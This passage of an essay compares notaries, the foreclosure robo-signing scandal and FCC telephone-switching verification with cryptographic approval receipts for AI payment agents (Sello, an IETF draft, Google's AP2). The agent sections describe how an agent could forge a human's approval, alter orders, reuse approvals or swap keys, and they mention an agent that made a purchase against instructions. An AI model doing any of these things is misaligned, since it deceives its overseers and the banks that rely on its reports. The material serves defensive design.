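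Breaking most of these rules doesn't invalidate the notarial act, although anyone harmed can still challenge the document itself. By contrast, an English court rejected Groffman's will over a mistake in the witnessing. The lenient rule protects people who relied on a certificate in good faith, but it also means a careless notary's certificate works as well as a careful one's until somebody challenges it.

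### Notarization by video

The drafters originally rejected video calls because they thought a notary could not properly identify or assess a person that way, but they changed their minds in 2018. The National Notary Association's *Model Notary Act of 2022* reports that over forty states have enacted some form of remote notarization.

Under the 2018 text, the notary and the signer must be able to see and hear each other in real time. A notary who doesn't know the signer can rely on a credible witness or use at least two different kinds of identity check from an outside service. In one kind, the service asks the signer personal questions and compares the answers with public or private data. In another, it examines the security features of an identity card. The notary must also be able to confirm that the signer signed the same document the notary has.

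The notary must make an audio and video recording, which must be kept for a suggested ten years. The certificate must disclose that the meeting was remote. The Commission revised these provisions in its *Amendments to Revised Uniform Law on Notarial Acts* (2021).

The recording gives a relying party better evidence. An auditor checking an ordinary notarization has only the notary's word and perhaps a journal entry, but after a remote one the auditor can watch Ruiz on video. The recording might still show Ruiz confirming a signature on an order that nobody read aloud. The drafters considered the online identity checks at least as reliable as a face-to-face meeting, but cheap, convincing imitations of faces and voices have probably weakened that claim since. Few companies would arrange a video call with a notary for every €4,800 invoice, but one might be worthwhile before the first payment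 to a new bank account.

### Four hundred documents a day

When American homeowners fall behind on a mortgage, the lender may foreclose, or take the house to recover the debt. In 23 states and other jurisdictions, the lender had to go to court first. Mortgage servicers, the companies that collect loan payments, brought many of these cases. Judges routinely decided them without a trial, relying on affidavits in which an employee swore to personal knowledge of the debt.

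On June 7, 2010, a lawyer for Nicole Bradbury, a homeowner in Maine, questioned Jeffrey Stephan under oath (*Oral deposition of Jeffrey D. Stephan*, Maine District Court, 2010). Stephan led the team that prepared foreclosure documents at the servicer GMAC Mortgage. He testified that he signed 6,000 to 8,000 documents a month, or about 400 a day, and that he might have been signing 10,000 a month the previous December.

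Outside lawyers supplied the affidavits with the figures already filled in. Stephan checked the amounts against GMAC's computer system and looked at the borrower's name, but he didn't read every paragraph or check that the exhibits were attached. He agreed that he didn't know whether anything apart from the balances and due date was true. His staff then took the signed papers to a notary. Stephan confirmed to the lawyer that he did not appear before the notary.

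Stephan testified that he checked the figures every time and that a typical affidavit of this kind took him five to ten minutes, although some accounts give the impression that he checked nothing. His testimony is hard to reconcile with the volume, since 400 documents in an eight-hour day leaves 72 seconds for each, though not all of them were affidavits. The ABA Journal reported that the admission led his employer, by then renamed Ally Financial, to halt evictions in 23 states.

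ProPublica's *Read the Depositions That Sparked the Foreclosure Scandal* collects similar testimony from employees of other companies. Erica Johnson-Seck of OneWest Bank testified that she spent "not more than 30 seconds" on each document. Beth Ann Cottrell of Chase testified that she had "personal knowledge that my staff has personal knowledge", which is hearsay presented as first-hand testimony. A former legal assistant at a Florida law firm described paralegals notarizing papers before anyone had signed them, and a manager who taught others to forge her signature. The firm's lawyer denied any misconduct.

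The Office of Inspector General at HUD, the federal housing department, then reviewed five large servicers. It concluded in *A Summary of the Foreclosure and Claims Process Reviews* (2012) that notaries at Bank of America, Chase and Wells Fargo had routinely notarized documents without seeing anyone sign. Some Wells Fargo notaries admitted to notarizing unsigned documents or lending out their stamps. Wells Fargo and Chase gave employees titles such as "vice president" solely so that they could sign. Over two years, the five servicers used flawed procedures to claim more than $4.1 billion in federal mortgage insurance on 34,357 homes. Mortgage News Daily's *OIG Audit* highlighted one Bank of America manager who signed 67,908 documents in two years.

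The banks maintained that they had not foreclosed on anyone wrongfully. Jamie Dimon, the head of JPMorgan Chase, said, "We're not evicting people who deserve to stay in their house." Most borrowers may have been behind on their payments, but the affidavits were poor evidence of it. The HUD inspectors also found that some of the debts Bank of America and Chase stated were unsupported or miscalculated.

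If a notary stamps every affidavit, whether or not the signer met the notary, the stamp is no evidence that they met. A judge who believed such an affidavit was relying on the fact that most borrowers in foreclosure owe money, which did not help a borrower who owed nothing.

### Why the notaries did not stop it

The volume alone made proper notarization almost impossible. Spending even one minute with a notary on each document would have taken Stephan nearly seven hours a day. His department had about six notaries, so each would have had to handle roughly 67 documents a day. Notaries at the servicers HUD reviewed also had other duties.

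The notaries also worked for the company that wanted the documents. Stephan testified that his pay did not depend on how many documents he or his department processed, and that he believed he was following GMAC's procedures. Still, a notary who insisted on watching every signature would have held up colleagues and annoyed a manager. Two Bank of America employees testified that they had raised concerns about the notary process and that management had told them to continue. One of the managers said she didn't recall this. The model law's ban on conflicts of interest would not have helped, because the law permits salaried notaries.

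Finally, hardly anyone checked the certificates. Stephan had given a deposition in a Florida case six months before his deposition in Bradbury's case, and his procedure hadn't changed in between. GMAC's notaries kept a log, which should have shown an implausible number of meetings if they filled it in honestly, but this was useful only if someone outside the department read it. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight and Legal Enforcement of the National Mortgage Settlement* traces the government investigations partly to employees' sworn statements in foreclosure lawsuits, so questioning by opposing lawyers exposed the practice. The court reporter who recorded Stephan's testimony for Bradbury's case was also a notary, but she was in the room with him, and lawyers for both sides were listening.

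In February 2012 the federal government and 49 state attorneys general announced a $25 billion settlement with the five servicers that HUD had reviewed. A federal judge finalized it that April, as Coffey reports in *$25 Billion Mortgage Fraud Settlement Marks Turning Point for Industry*. More than $20 billion was for relief to borrowers, such as reducing what they owed. The servicers agreed to train the employees who signed affidavits and to ensure they had personally reviewed reliable evidence. The servicers also had to stop paying volume-based incentives, according to Mondaq's *Final Agreement Filed in Attorneys General $25 Billion Settlement with Servicers*.

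An independent monitor would check compliance. National Mortgage Professional's *Landmark $25 Billion Servicing Agreement Filed in Federal Court* lists penalties of up to $1 million per violation, or $5 million for certain repeat violations. The settlement left the authorities free to bring criminal cases.

The *Settlement Term Sheet* (2014), from a later case against another servicer, Ocwen, gives a fuller list of such standards. Employees must have reasonable time to verify what they sign, and must sign by hand unless the court accepts electronic filing. The company must also keep records identifying every document each of its notaries has notarized.

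The ban on volume-based pay would have made no difference to Stephan, if his testimony was accurate. The rules about time and records address his case more directly, because anyone who sees 400 signatures in one day can work out how little time went into each. But the company could still employ the notaries, so the outside monitor was probably the more important change.

A company that runs a payment agent could easily recreate GMAC's arrangement in software. It might add a program that stamps each approval record "verified" and let the agent trigger it. The stamp would then be as easy to misuse as the notary stamps that were borrowed at Wells Fargo. An auditor could at least count the records. 400 careful approvals by Ruiz in one day would be as implausible as Stephan's affidavits, even if Ruiz, flooded with requests, had clicked "approve" on all of them.

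### Receipts from the service that receives a request

*Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) applies the idea of a notary to AI agents. Most current tools for monitoring agents collect records from the agent itself or from the company that runs it. Figuera proposes a protocol called Sello, in which the outside service an agent contacts, such as a bank or an online shop, signs a receipt for what it observed.

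If Ruiz's company and its bank both used Sello, the Norden payment would go like this:

1. The agent holds a signed authorization token, a digital pass that contains the company's public encryption key.
2. The agent sends the bank the token and a request to pay Norden €4,800.
3. The bank checks the signature on the token, then makes the payment or refuses it.
4. The bank writes a receipt giving the type of action, the result, the time, and digests of the request and the bank's reply.
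5. The bank encrypts the receipt so that only the company can read it, and signs it with the bank's own private key.
6. The bank sends the receipt to a public log, which allows additions but not deletions. Independent witnesses sign the state of the log, so that its operator can't quietly rewrite it.

The company later searches the log for that token's receipts, checks the bank's signature and decrypts the receipts. The encryption key has to be inside the signed token, where changing it would invalidate the token's signature. If the agent could choose the key, it might substitute another one, and the company couldn't read its own receipts.

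The bank would need very little extra computing. In Figuera's tests on a laptop, creating a receipt took about 0.45 milliseconds and checking one took about 0.28, not counting the time to reach a real public log. Each receipt was under half a kilobyte.

The receipt would give Norden strong evidence that someone using the agent's token asked the bank for a particular payment and that the bank carried it out. The agent could not forge the receipt without the bank's key. If someone later changed the amount in the agent's log from €4,800 to €480, the digest of the original request would expose the change, but the company would need a copy of that request because the receipt doesn't contain the amount. Receipts for both October and November would also show that the agent had paid twice, which would matter if Ruiz had approved only one payment.

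None of this shows that Ruiz approved anything. Sello's standard receipt has no field for human approval, and the bank saw only the agent's request. The bank would issue the same receipt if Ruiz had approved the payment, if a colleague had used Ruiz's computer, or if the agent had invented Ruiz's answer. Sello lets the bank add its own fields, but if the bank copied the words "approved by M. Ruiz" from the agent, the field would still be relayed consent, with the bank's signature on it.

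The comparison with notaries is also a little generous to the services. A notary can't act on a document to which the notary is a party, but a bank that pays without authorization may have to refund the money, so it has an interest in what its receipts record. The bank signs the receipt before any dispute begins, which helps. Figuera acknowledges that a single receipt can't reveal whether a service has colluded with the agent's operator, and suggests comparing receipts from several services. The design is still a clear improvement on a signature made by the company that runs the agent. Several rival systems that Figuera reviews put the signing key with that company or on equipment it controls, which makes them closer to GMAC's in-house notaries.

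Receipts can also be missing. An agent that acts without contacting a participating service leaves none. A log operator could also return only ten of twenty receipts, and all ten would pass every check. Figuera proposes sending receipts to several logs, downloading a whole log and searching it, or having the log sign a statement that its answer is complete. Missing receipts are easier to detect for payments than for most other actions, because the company can compare the receipts with its bank statement.

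Figuera says that no services issue these receipts and sees no present reason for them to start. Regulators could require receipts, or payment systems could settle only transactions that have them. Figuera mentions that the logging duty in the EU's AI Act could be used to push for receipts, but that duty probably doesn't cover the Norden agent.

Even universal adoption wouldn't prove the approval unless the bank received evidence of it from a source other than the agent. Ruiz could sign the approval with a key the agent can't use, and the bank could record that signature in its receipt. Or the service that signs the receipt could ask Ruiz directly.

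## Independent verification of telephone sales

A sales representative who reports that a customer agreed to change telephone companies is much like an agent reporting that Ruiz said yes. Often nobody else heard the answer, and the representative may earn a commission only if the customer agreed. US rules therefore let a telephone company prove consent by having an outsider ask the customer again before the switch is made.

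### Switching customers who never agreed

Slamming is changing someone's telephone company without their permission. The practice grew out of the breakup of AT&T in the 1980s, according to *Protecting Consumers from Unauthorized Carrier Changes and Related Unauthorized Charges* (2025) by the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telephone companies and calls them carriers. After the breakup, customers could choose a separate carrier for long-distance calls. To gain a customer, a long-distance carrier sent a change request to the customer's local carrier, which had not heard the sales call. The local carrier was a relying party, like a bank that receives the Norden order from an agent.

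The FCC processed 8,761 slamming complaints in 1995, 12,795 in 1996, 20,475 in 1997 and 20,154 in 1998. These figures include only people who noticed and complained. In 1996 Congress made it illegal for a carrier to submit or carry out a switch without following verification procedures set by the FCC.

### What the rule requires

The main procedures are in a regulation called 47 CFR 64.1120, which the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, still listed in June 2026. A carrier that wants to take over a customer must first obtain the customer's authorization and then confirm it in one of four ways:

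1. The customer signs a letter, on paper or electronically. The letter must be separate from any sales offer, so that nobody switches carriers by signing up for a prize.
2. The customer calls a toll-free number from the telephone line that is to be switched, and the system automatically records the number of that line.
3. An independent third party obtains the customer's spoken authorization, along with identifying data such as a date of birth.
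4. For service within a state, the carrier follows a procedure set by that state.

The third method, third-party verification, suits telephone sales because the customer can confirm the switch without signing anything or making another call. The carrier and its marketing agents may not own, manage, control or direct the verifier. The verifier must have no financial incentive to confirm switches, because a verifier paid for each "yes" would have the same reason as the salesperson to hear one. The verifier must also work in a separate location, which makes it harder for sales staff to pressure them.

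A salesperson may set up a three-way call with the customer and the verifier, but must hang up once everyone is connected. Otherwise the salesperson could prompt the customer or explain away a worrying question. The verifier can be an automated system, as long as the customer can ask for a live person at any time.

The verifier must establish:

- the date and the customer's identity
- that this person is allowed to change the carrier, wants to change it, and understands that this is a change of carrier and not an upgrade or a combined bill
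- the name of the new carrier, the telephone numbers to be switched and the types of service involved

The question about understanding addresses a common trick, in which the salesperson describes the switch as a discount from the customer's existing carrier. The list of numbers and services specifies the change the customer is consenting to. Verifiers may not promote the carrier's services. They must use the language of the sales call so that customers can understand the questions.

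The whole verification must be recorded, and the carrier must keep the recording for at least two years. A customer can listen to it and dispute the voice or the answers, but Ruiz could not check a typed "approved" that way. FCC staff once rejected a Verizon verification in which the customer answered by pressing keys, because the rule requires spoken consent. Verizon asked the FCC to reconsider.

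The local company must carry out the switch promptly and is not allowed to do its own verification. It might be losing a customer to the new carrier, so it could use a verification call to delay the change or talk the customer out of it.

### Customers misled before verification began

A verifier does not hear the sales call. In one case the FCC describes, a salesperson for the carrier Clear Rate falsely told a woman that her carrier, Verizon, had gone out of business. A customer who believes this can truthfully tell a verifier that she wants to switch and understands what she is doing.

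In June 2018 the FCC (2018) added an explicit ban on such misrepresentations to its rules, effective that August. If a customer credibly alleges that a salesperson lied, the carrier must now produce persuasive evidence that the salesperson didn't. If the FCC finds that the salesperson lied about something important, the customer's authorization is invalid, no matter how good the verification was. The rule doesn't require carriers to record sales calls, but in a 2024 order about Clear Rate, the FCC noted that a complete recording may be a carrier's best defense.

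The FCC also barred any carrier it penalizes for breaking the third-party verification rules from using that method for five years. It dropped a requirement that customers consent separately to each service sold, which could confuse them, according to the Benton Institute's *FCC Bans Misrepresentation in Sales Calls & Unauthorized Charges*. Asking more questions doesn't necessarily produce better consent, as the coding testers who approved dangerous commands also showed.

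### The Tele Circuit recordings

The FCC (2018) proposed fining Tele Circuit, a long-distance carrier, $5,323,322. It accused the company of switching customers to its service without permission, adding unauthorized charges to their bills and giving investigators fabricated recordings of consent. Some customers had listened to the recordings of their supposed consent and said they were false.

In its final decision three years later, the *Forfeiture Order* (2021), the FCC found that Tele Circuit had slammed 24 customers, but it did not adopt the earlier finding about fabricated recordings. It cut the fine to $4,145,000 by removing the $1,178,322 it had proposed for six such recordings.

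Tele Circuit had argued that its verifier was a separate business that made and kept the recordings, and that the verifier's pay did not depend on how many switches it confirmed. The company thus successfully defended itself with conditions meant to protect customers. The FCC decided that Tele Circuit could reasonably have believed the recordings. The agency still had "concerns about the authenticity" of them, but its order did not decide whether anyone had forged them. It also noted that the six customers had mainly disputed particular information in the recordings.

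The contract may show that the verifier was not paid extra for confirming a sale, but a carrier that chooses its verifier can usually replace one that rejects too many sales. The salaried notaries at GMAC were under similar pressure.

None of the 24 slamming findings depended on forgery. Tele Circuit produced no verification for nine customers. It had recordings for the other 15, but the verifiers had not confirmed that the customers wanted and understood a change of carrier. The scripts referred to choosing Tele Circuit as a "home service provider", which a customer could take to mean a new plan. Tele Circuit replied that its name came up repeatedly during the calls, but the FCC held that context could not replace the required questions. In a 2019 order about 15 complaints against another carrier, USTLD, the FCC made the same distinction between changing a service and changing the company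 that provides it.

Four of the Tele Circuit complaints also described deception on the sales call. Three customers said the caller had claimed to be from AT&T, and one said the caller had described a government program for households on fixed incomes. Tele Circuit argued that the recordings proved these customers knew what they were choosing. The FCC answered that the violation was complete before the verifier spoke.

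Other cases involved stronger allegations of forgery. The FCC proposed a $9,065,000 penalty against a carrier called GPSPS in its *Notice of Apparent Liability for Forfeiture* (2015), alleging that the company had relied on fabricated recordings. Customers insisted they had had no contact with the company before it switched them. The FCC affirmed the penalty the same year. *Interesting FCC Enforcement Actions February 2016 Edition* (2016) describes similar allegations against four more carriers, with proposed fines totaling $29.6 million.

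### What the telephone bill revealed

The Tele Circuit investigation began with complaints. FCC staff reviewed more than 100 of them, contacted customers, and obtained their telephone bills and data from their carriers. Slammed customers who made long-distance calls generally noticed the switch on the first bill with the new charges, because it listed each call at Tele Circuit's higher rates. Those who made none saw only a recurring monthly charge, which is easier to miss.

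Since 1999 the FCC has required phone bills to name the company behind each charge and to highlight any company that did not bill the customer the month before. The bill is a separate check because it results from the switch, regardless of what the customer told the verifier. A dishonest carrier can mislead the customer and forge the recording, but it can't easily hide the bill and still collect the money.

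A notice the carrier sends voluntarily is much weaker. Tele Circuit said it made "Welcome Calls" to new customers before charging them, but no one who complained reported receiving one.

Customers also have a reason to check their bills. Under the rules in the eCFR, a slammed customer who hasn't yet paid owes nothing for the first 30 days of service after the switch. If the customer has paid, the slammer owes the rightful carrier 150% of what the customer paid, and the carrier then owes the customer a refund or credit.

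This could also tempt someone who did agree to deny having done so. Tele Circuit claimed that some customers had forgotten or might be lying, and that elderly people might deny a switch when an exasperated son or daughter asked about it. The FCC found no evidence of this in the complaints. It believed them because they were detailed and consistent without repeating one another. A single denial from Ruiz would be harder to assess, with no other complaints to compare it with.

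A bill can also arrive too late or reach the wrong person. One man complained on behalf of his 94-year-old mother, whose telephone service was cut off before the person managing her affairs knew that anyone had switched it. She had no other way to call for help in an emergency.

Bayes' rule shows how much a later notice can add. Suppose that 60% of people would object to a notice of something they hadn't approved, and that 1% would object to something they had approved, perhaps because they forgot. Suppose also that the Norden log line has already raised the odds of approval to 27 to 1, or about 96%. If Ruiz receives a notice and objects, the odds fall by a factor of 60, to 0.45 to 1, or about 31%, which is a strong reason to investigate. If Ruiz doesn't object, the odds rise by a factor of 99/40, to about 67 to 1, or 98.5%. Silence is therefore modest evidence of approval, and it is no evidence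 if Ruiz never opens the notice.

### The decline in complaints

In 2003 the FCC issued more than 1,500 orders on slamming complaints. In 2025 it had issued none by July and had received no complaint that described a slam. The decline can't be credited to the verification rule alone, because the market changed too. Far fewer people now buy separate long-distance service, and the rule doesn't cover mobile or internet calling. Most of the recent slamming complaints were about switches to those services, so the FCC did not count them as slams even if a salesperson had lied.

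In 2025 the commission proposed abolishing third-party verification and the other prescribed methods. Carriers would instead design their own reasonable procedures. In a dispute, they would have to prove with clear and convincing evidence that they had followed those procedures and had not misled the customer. This standard of proof is demanding, but a carrier could meet it even if the procedure had failed.

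The FCC would, however, still require bills to clearly identify any change of carrier. If it has to choose between the verifier and this later notice, the notice is probably better to keep, because it costs little to send and reaches customers whom a dishonest seller never put through to a verifier.

### A call and a notice for Ruiz

For the Norden payment, the company that runs the agent corresponds to the carrier seeking the switch, and the bank corresponds to the local telephone company. The bank should choose the caller, which could be an outside service or its own staff. The ban on verification by the local company has no obvious equivalent, because the bank doesn't lose a customer by paying Norden.

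The caller would dial a number that Ruiz had registered with the bank. The agent could trigger the call, but it could not supply the number or stay on the line. If the agent can answer Ruiz's office telephone, the caller needs a different number. A date of birth would also be poor proof of identity if the agent can read the staff files. The bank could send a prompt to Ruiz's phone instead of calling, provided the agent can't respond to the prompt.

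The bank should pay the caller the same fee whether Ruiz says yes, says no or doesn't answer, and recover the cost through ordinary account charges. If the company itself hired the caller, it could switch to a more agreeable one after a few refusals.

The caller would read the details from the payment order that the bank had received, and ask whether Ruiz:

- is allowed to approve a payment of this size
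- wants to pay €4,800 to Norden Supplies for invoice 2217, into the account the caller reads out
- understands that this is a new payment and not a correction to an earlier one

These questions would catch a wrong amount or account and make it harder to pass off October's approval as November's. They would not help if someone had already deceived Ruiz, for example with a false invoice, because Ruiz would answer yes to all of them. The agent's messages to Ruiz before the call correspond to the sales call, so the company should keep them too.

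The telephone rule leaves recordings with the carrier, and Tele Circuit failed to produce any for nine customers. The bank should therefore keep the Norden recording, or have the caller keep it, for as long as anyone could dispute the payment, and Ruiz should be able to listen to it.

Like live witnesses, calls would suit large sums and new bank accounts, while later notices could cover every payment. The company's bank statement is not enough, because it shows that €4,800 went to Norden but not that anyone claimed Ruiz's approval. Ruiz may not see the statement anyway, and a genuine invoice would look perfectly normal on it. To include Ruiz's name in a notice, the bank would need the company to send the claimed approval with each payment order. The notice might then read:

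> Norden Supplies received €4,800 from your company on 3 November for invoice 2217. The company's payment agent reported that you approved this at 14:02. If you did not, call the bank.

The bank should send this straight to Ruiz, since an agent that sorts the company's email could file it away unread. Ruiz might stop reading if dozens arrived every week, so a weekly list could work better for small payments. However, it would give the bank less time to recover the money. The company could test whether Ruiz reads the list by occasionally adding a payment that never happened. This would also give a rough estimate of how often Ruiz objects to unapproved payments, a figure the calculation above had to assume.

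The notice would also help the bank judge a late denial. If Ruiz received it in November and first objected in March, after falling out with the company, the bank could reasonably ask why Ruiz had waited.

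## Approvals signed with the overseer's own key

If Ruiz had signed the approval with a private key, the bank could check it at once instead of telephoning Ruiz and waiting for an answer. An auditor could check it again years later without contacting anyone. The agent could even deliver the approval to the bank, since any change it made would invalidate the signature.

*Authorization Receipts for High-Risk Agent Actions* (Schrock, 2026) sets out a detailed procedure for approvals signed with the overseer's own key, in response to two weaknesses in ordinary business software. First, access controls decide who may log in and what they may do, so they don't catch a fraud in which a thief emails an authorized employee and tricks them into changing a supplier's bank details. Second, when software asks for a person's approval, it typically records a click in a database that the approval system's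 operator can edit.

### From payment order to receipt

The procedure involves an agent that proposes an action, an approval service that passes requests around, an approver with a signing key, and an executor, the system that carries out the action. For the Norden payment, Ruiz is the approver and the bank is the executor. Under the version that Schrock published in August 2026, it would go like this:

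1. The agent proposes the payment. Software writes the order in one standard form, with the amount, currency, Norden's account, the invoice number, the agent's name and the time.
2. The software computes the order's digest.
3. The approval service prepares a statement for Ruiz to sign. It contains the order's digest, the exact version of the company's approval policy, the bank's name as the intended recipient, Ruiz's identifier, single-use random numbers and an expiry time, which is fifteen minutes away in Schrock's example.
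4. Ruiz's phone displays the order. Ruiz confirms with a fingerprint or PIN, and the phone signs the statement's digest with a private key stored in the phone.
5. The bank recomputes both digests, checks the signature, and confirms the recipient, the policy and the expiry time.
6. The bank marks the approval as used and makes the payment.
7. The approval service puts the order, the signed statement and the time of use into a receipt, and enters the receipt in a log designed to reveal later changes.

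The standard form matters because two programs might write the same order with its fields in a different sequence, which would produce different digests. Software must also reject ambiguous data, such as an order with two "amount" fields, because one program might read the first and another the second.

The policy version also prevents an approval given under one policy from being used under another. Suppose Ruiz signs when one approver is enough for €4,800, and the company then starts requiring two. Ruiz's signature would not satisfy the new policy, because it covers the old version.

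Ruiz can also sign a refusal, which ends that request for good. If the company asked again and got approval, an auditor could compare the two answers. When the bank can't get something it needs, such as a current list of canceled keys, it must treat the result as undetermined, not as a pass. Even a perfect result doesn't oblige the bank to pay. Schrock calls the receipt "evidence, not authorization", and the bank still applies its own rules.

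### A changed amount, a reused approval and a forged one

Suppose the agent changes the amount to €48,000 after Ruiz signs. The bank computes the digest of the altered order and finds that it doesn't match the digest in Ruiz's statement. The agent could put the new digest into the statement, but then the statement would no longer match Ruiz's signature. The bank refuses the payment in both cases. But if the agent had changed the amount before Ruiz signed, every check would pass, and only an accurate display on the phone could have warned Ruiz.

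If the agent presents October's approval again in November, the bank finds its random number on the list of used ones and refuses. The approval would also have expired weeks earlier, so the list matters most during the first fifteen minutes, when an agent that gets no reply might send the same payment twice. The bank has to check the number and mark it as used in a single step, or two copies that arrive together could both pass.

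In June, Schrock promised that an approval could be used only once anywhere. By August, the promise covered only systems that share a list of used approvals, because one bank can't see another's list. Naming the recipient in the signed statement, which the June version didn't do, would prevent most reuse elsewhere, because a second bank would see that the approval was meant for a different bank.

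Finally, suppose the agent writes the whole record itself while Ruiz is at lunch. It can fill in every field, but it can't produce Ruiz's signature, so the signature check fails. The agent could create a new key and label it as Ruiz's, so the bank needs a reliable list of who owns each key, which Schrock calls the approver directory. The company has to sign the directory, because an approval service that controlled it could add its own key under Ruiz's name.

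That rule protects the company from the approval service, but it doesn't protect Ruiz or the bank from the company. A directory that the company signed would be weak evidence in a dispute over whether the company invented Ruiz's approval. The bank would do better to register Ruiz's key directly, which the procedure allows.

Schrock recommends keeping the key on a phone or a small security device that requires a fingerprint or PIN. Approvers can instead keep it in ordinary software on their computer, but an agent working on that computer might be able to use it. In some older systems, the approval service holds the key and signs for the approver after a login. Schrock advises anyone relying on such a receipt to treat it as the service's own assertion, so it is still relayed consent even though it is signed.

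Zhao's objection to an agent's log doesn't apply in the same way when the signing key is in Ruiz's phone. The agent could write the Norden line without Ruiz's approval, but it can't produce the signed version alone.

### A log that reveals later changes

Ruiz's signature protects the contents of a receipt, but it can't show that someone has deleted a receipt or added one long after the event. The log, which is structured as a Merkle tree, is meant to reveal those changes. Software computes a digest for each receipt, joins the digests in pairs, and computes a digest for each pair, repeating this until one digest, called the root, is left. Changing or removing any receipt changes the root. The log's operator signs the root along with the number of entries, and outsiders can keep copies.

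The operator can show that the Norden receipt is in the log without handing over the other receipts. It supplies the neighboring digest at each level of the tree, and the auditor combines these with the Norden digest to recompute the root. The log in Schrock's example has 90,210 entries, and 17 digests are enough because a tree with 17 levels of pairs has room for 2¹⁷, or 131,072, entries. The receipt includes these digests and the signed root, so an auditor who already has the right public keys can check everything offline.

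A dishonest operator could still keep two logs and sign both roots. The bank might see a log with the Norden receipt while the auditor sees one without it. The bank and the auditor would discover this only by comparing roots, so Schrock recommends that independent witnesses sign each root or that operators exchange roots. Several programs controlled by one company don't count as independent.

The log also helps if someone steals Ruiz's key in December. The thief could sign an approval and date it November 3, and the signature would not show that the date was false. But if an outsider had kept a root from early November, the company could prove that a genuine receipt already existed then, which it could not do for the thief's receipt.

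Like the chain of digests that Dai and colleagues tested, a Merkle tree would preserve invented log entries along with true ones. An invented approval can be detected because it lacks Ruiz's signature.

### One company's draft

Schrock's text is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which standardizes internet protocols. The IETF's website lists the draft as an individual submission that has not entered any route to publication. The August version expires on February 17, 2027, unless Schrock updates it.

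Schrock works for EMILIA Protocol, Inc., which sells products built on the receipts. The company advertises its *FinGuard* product as protection against wire fraud and offers a 30-day pilot for one workflow, such as changes to a supplier's payment details. The protocol is open, but the company charges for related services, including hosting and compliance tools. It therefore gains if banks and auditors come to expect such receipts.

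Still, Schrock is unusually frank about what the company has and hasn't tested. Computer-checked models show that, under their assumptions, nobody can reuse an approval or approve their own request. The models don't cover deployments where people can bypass the check. Three programs for verifying receipts give matching results, but all come from the same project. A separately written program passed 164 tests in July, when the test set was smaller than it is now. Only one program implements the check the bank would make before paying, and its 27 test cases came from the project.

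Under the written procedure, verifiers should give less credit to a directory that only the approval service has signed. This feature matters for Ruiz, but the project's own software doesn't have it yet, so a buyer would have to check who signs the directory.

The draft has no official standing, but its design is believable because the basic parts are older and better tested. Its value to a bank depends mostly on who checks the signature before payment. If the bank verifies Ruiz's signature before paying, nobody at the company can bypass the check. If the company's own software does it, the check can stop a mistaken agent but not a person who controls that software. If nobody verifies the signature before payment, the receipt can only help settle a dispute afterwards.

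### Google's signed mandates

Google announced its Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) for purchases by AI agents in September 2025. It released the current version, 0.2, on April 28, 2026, according to PPC Land's *FIDO Alliance forms working groups to lock down AI agent payments*. Google also gave AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that develops standards for signing in without passwords. Google says in *We're donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* that the transfer should keep AP2 independent of any one platform. Nishant Kaushik, the alliance's chief technology officer, describes plans to standardize AP2 together with Verifiable Intent, a format for evidence of a user's wishes that Mastercard developed with Google.

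AP2 uses mandates, which are signed digital statements of what a user has authorized. A checkout mandate for the goods goes to the shop, and a payment mandate for the money goes to the companies that handle the payment. The shop first signs its offer, and the mandates for the final purchase include a digest of that offer, so a change to the goods or the price could be detected.

Under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the agent drafts the mandates and sends them for the user's consent to a "trusted surface", a screen run by ordinary software with no language model involved in the communication. The specification requires this because it treats the agent as a potential attacker.

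Suppose Ruiz's company orders goods from Norden's online shop. If Ruiz is available, Norden signs an offer for €4,800, the trusted surface shows Ruiz the final order, and Ruiz signs both mandates. Norden checks the checkout mandate against its offer, and the payment companies check the payment mandate. Norden and its payment processor then return signed receipts showing whether they accepted.

Ruiz might instead want the agent to wait and buy the goods once the price falls below €5,000. Under AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, the agent first states its interpretation of Ruiz's request, and Ruiz confirms it, for example with a fingerprint. Ruiz then signs "open" mandates, which state the conditions and contain the agent's public key. When Norden's price drops to €4,800, the agent signs "closed" mandates for that purchase with its own key. Norden and the payment companies receive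 the closed mandates and the conditions that apply to them, and ordinary software checks that the purchase meets those conditions.

| | Approved on the spot | Made later under standing instructions |
|---|---|---|
| What Ruiz sees before signing | The final goods and price | The conditions for a purchase |
| What Ruiz signs | The closed mandates | The open mandates |
| Who signs for the final purchase | Ruiz | The agent |
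| What the company must check | Ruiz's approval of this order | Ruiz's conditions, and whether this order meets them |

If M. Ruiz signs conditions in advance and the agent later makes a purchase under them, the entry "approved by M. Ruiz, 14:02" would be false even if everything had gone as Ruiz wished. An accurate entry would record the agent's purchase at 14:02 and the earlier date on which Ruiz signed the conditions. The difference would matter if Ruiz denied approving the order, because Ruiz might never have seen it.

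Standing instructions work only as well as software can test them. One of AP2's examples is an order for two concert tickets close to the main stage, for no more than $1,000. Software can easily check the price limit, but someone has to define "close", for example as a list of seating areas. A shop that is unsure whether it can meet the user's needs may require the user to return and confirm.

AP2 forbids the agent to present another open mandate until it has received a rejection of the previous one, so that it can't approve several purchases under the same instructions. But the agent is a potential attacker and could ignore this rule. To enforce it, the payment companies would need their own list of used mandates, like the bank's list of random numbers in Schrock's procedure.

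AP2 also doesn't always require the user's signature, since a shop can rely on a list of trusted agent providers instead of a key belonging to the user. A mandate accepted this way shows that the provider reported Ruiz's consent, and its value depends on the provider's honesty and care. One company may also fill several roles in AP2, and the agent's provider can supply the trusted surface in its own app. This is a bit like GMAC employing its own notaries, although the trusted surface must be ordinary software, which at least keeps the model from writing the user's answer on that screen.

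EMVCo, which manages technical standards for payment cards, has asked for comments on a draft framework for purchases made by AI agents. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) reports that the framework would give the companies involved in a card payment access to information about what the consumer authorized, which they don't routinely exchange today.

### Accurate records of different things

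In August 2026, Luitel criticized the state of these records, citing the shirt that an agent bought against instructions. The shop, the agent's provider and the payment service could each have an accurate record even if nothing linked the charge to the task.

AP2 might have prevented that purchase if the shop had required a mandate for it instead of accepting the agent's general access, because a request to look for a shirt shouldn't produce permission to buy one. But AP2 doesn't specify how the agent turns a user's request into a draft mandate. If Ruiz asked for a price comparison and the agent drafted an order, Ruiz might sign it in a hurry, and the mandate would accurately record an order that Ruiz never asked for.

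Luitel proposes that the agent's provider keep the user's original words with the limits derived from them, and that the user approve those limits before the agent starts. Every request would carry a reference number for the task, which each company would include in its own records. The number alone gives no permission, so the provider would also sign a record tying it to the limits. The shop would check the limits before selling.

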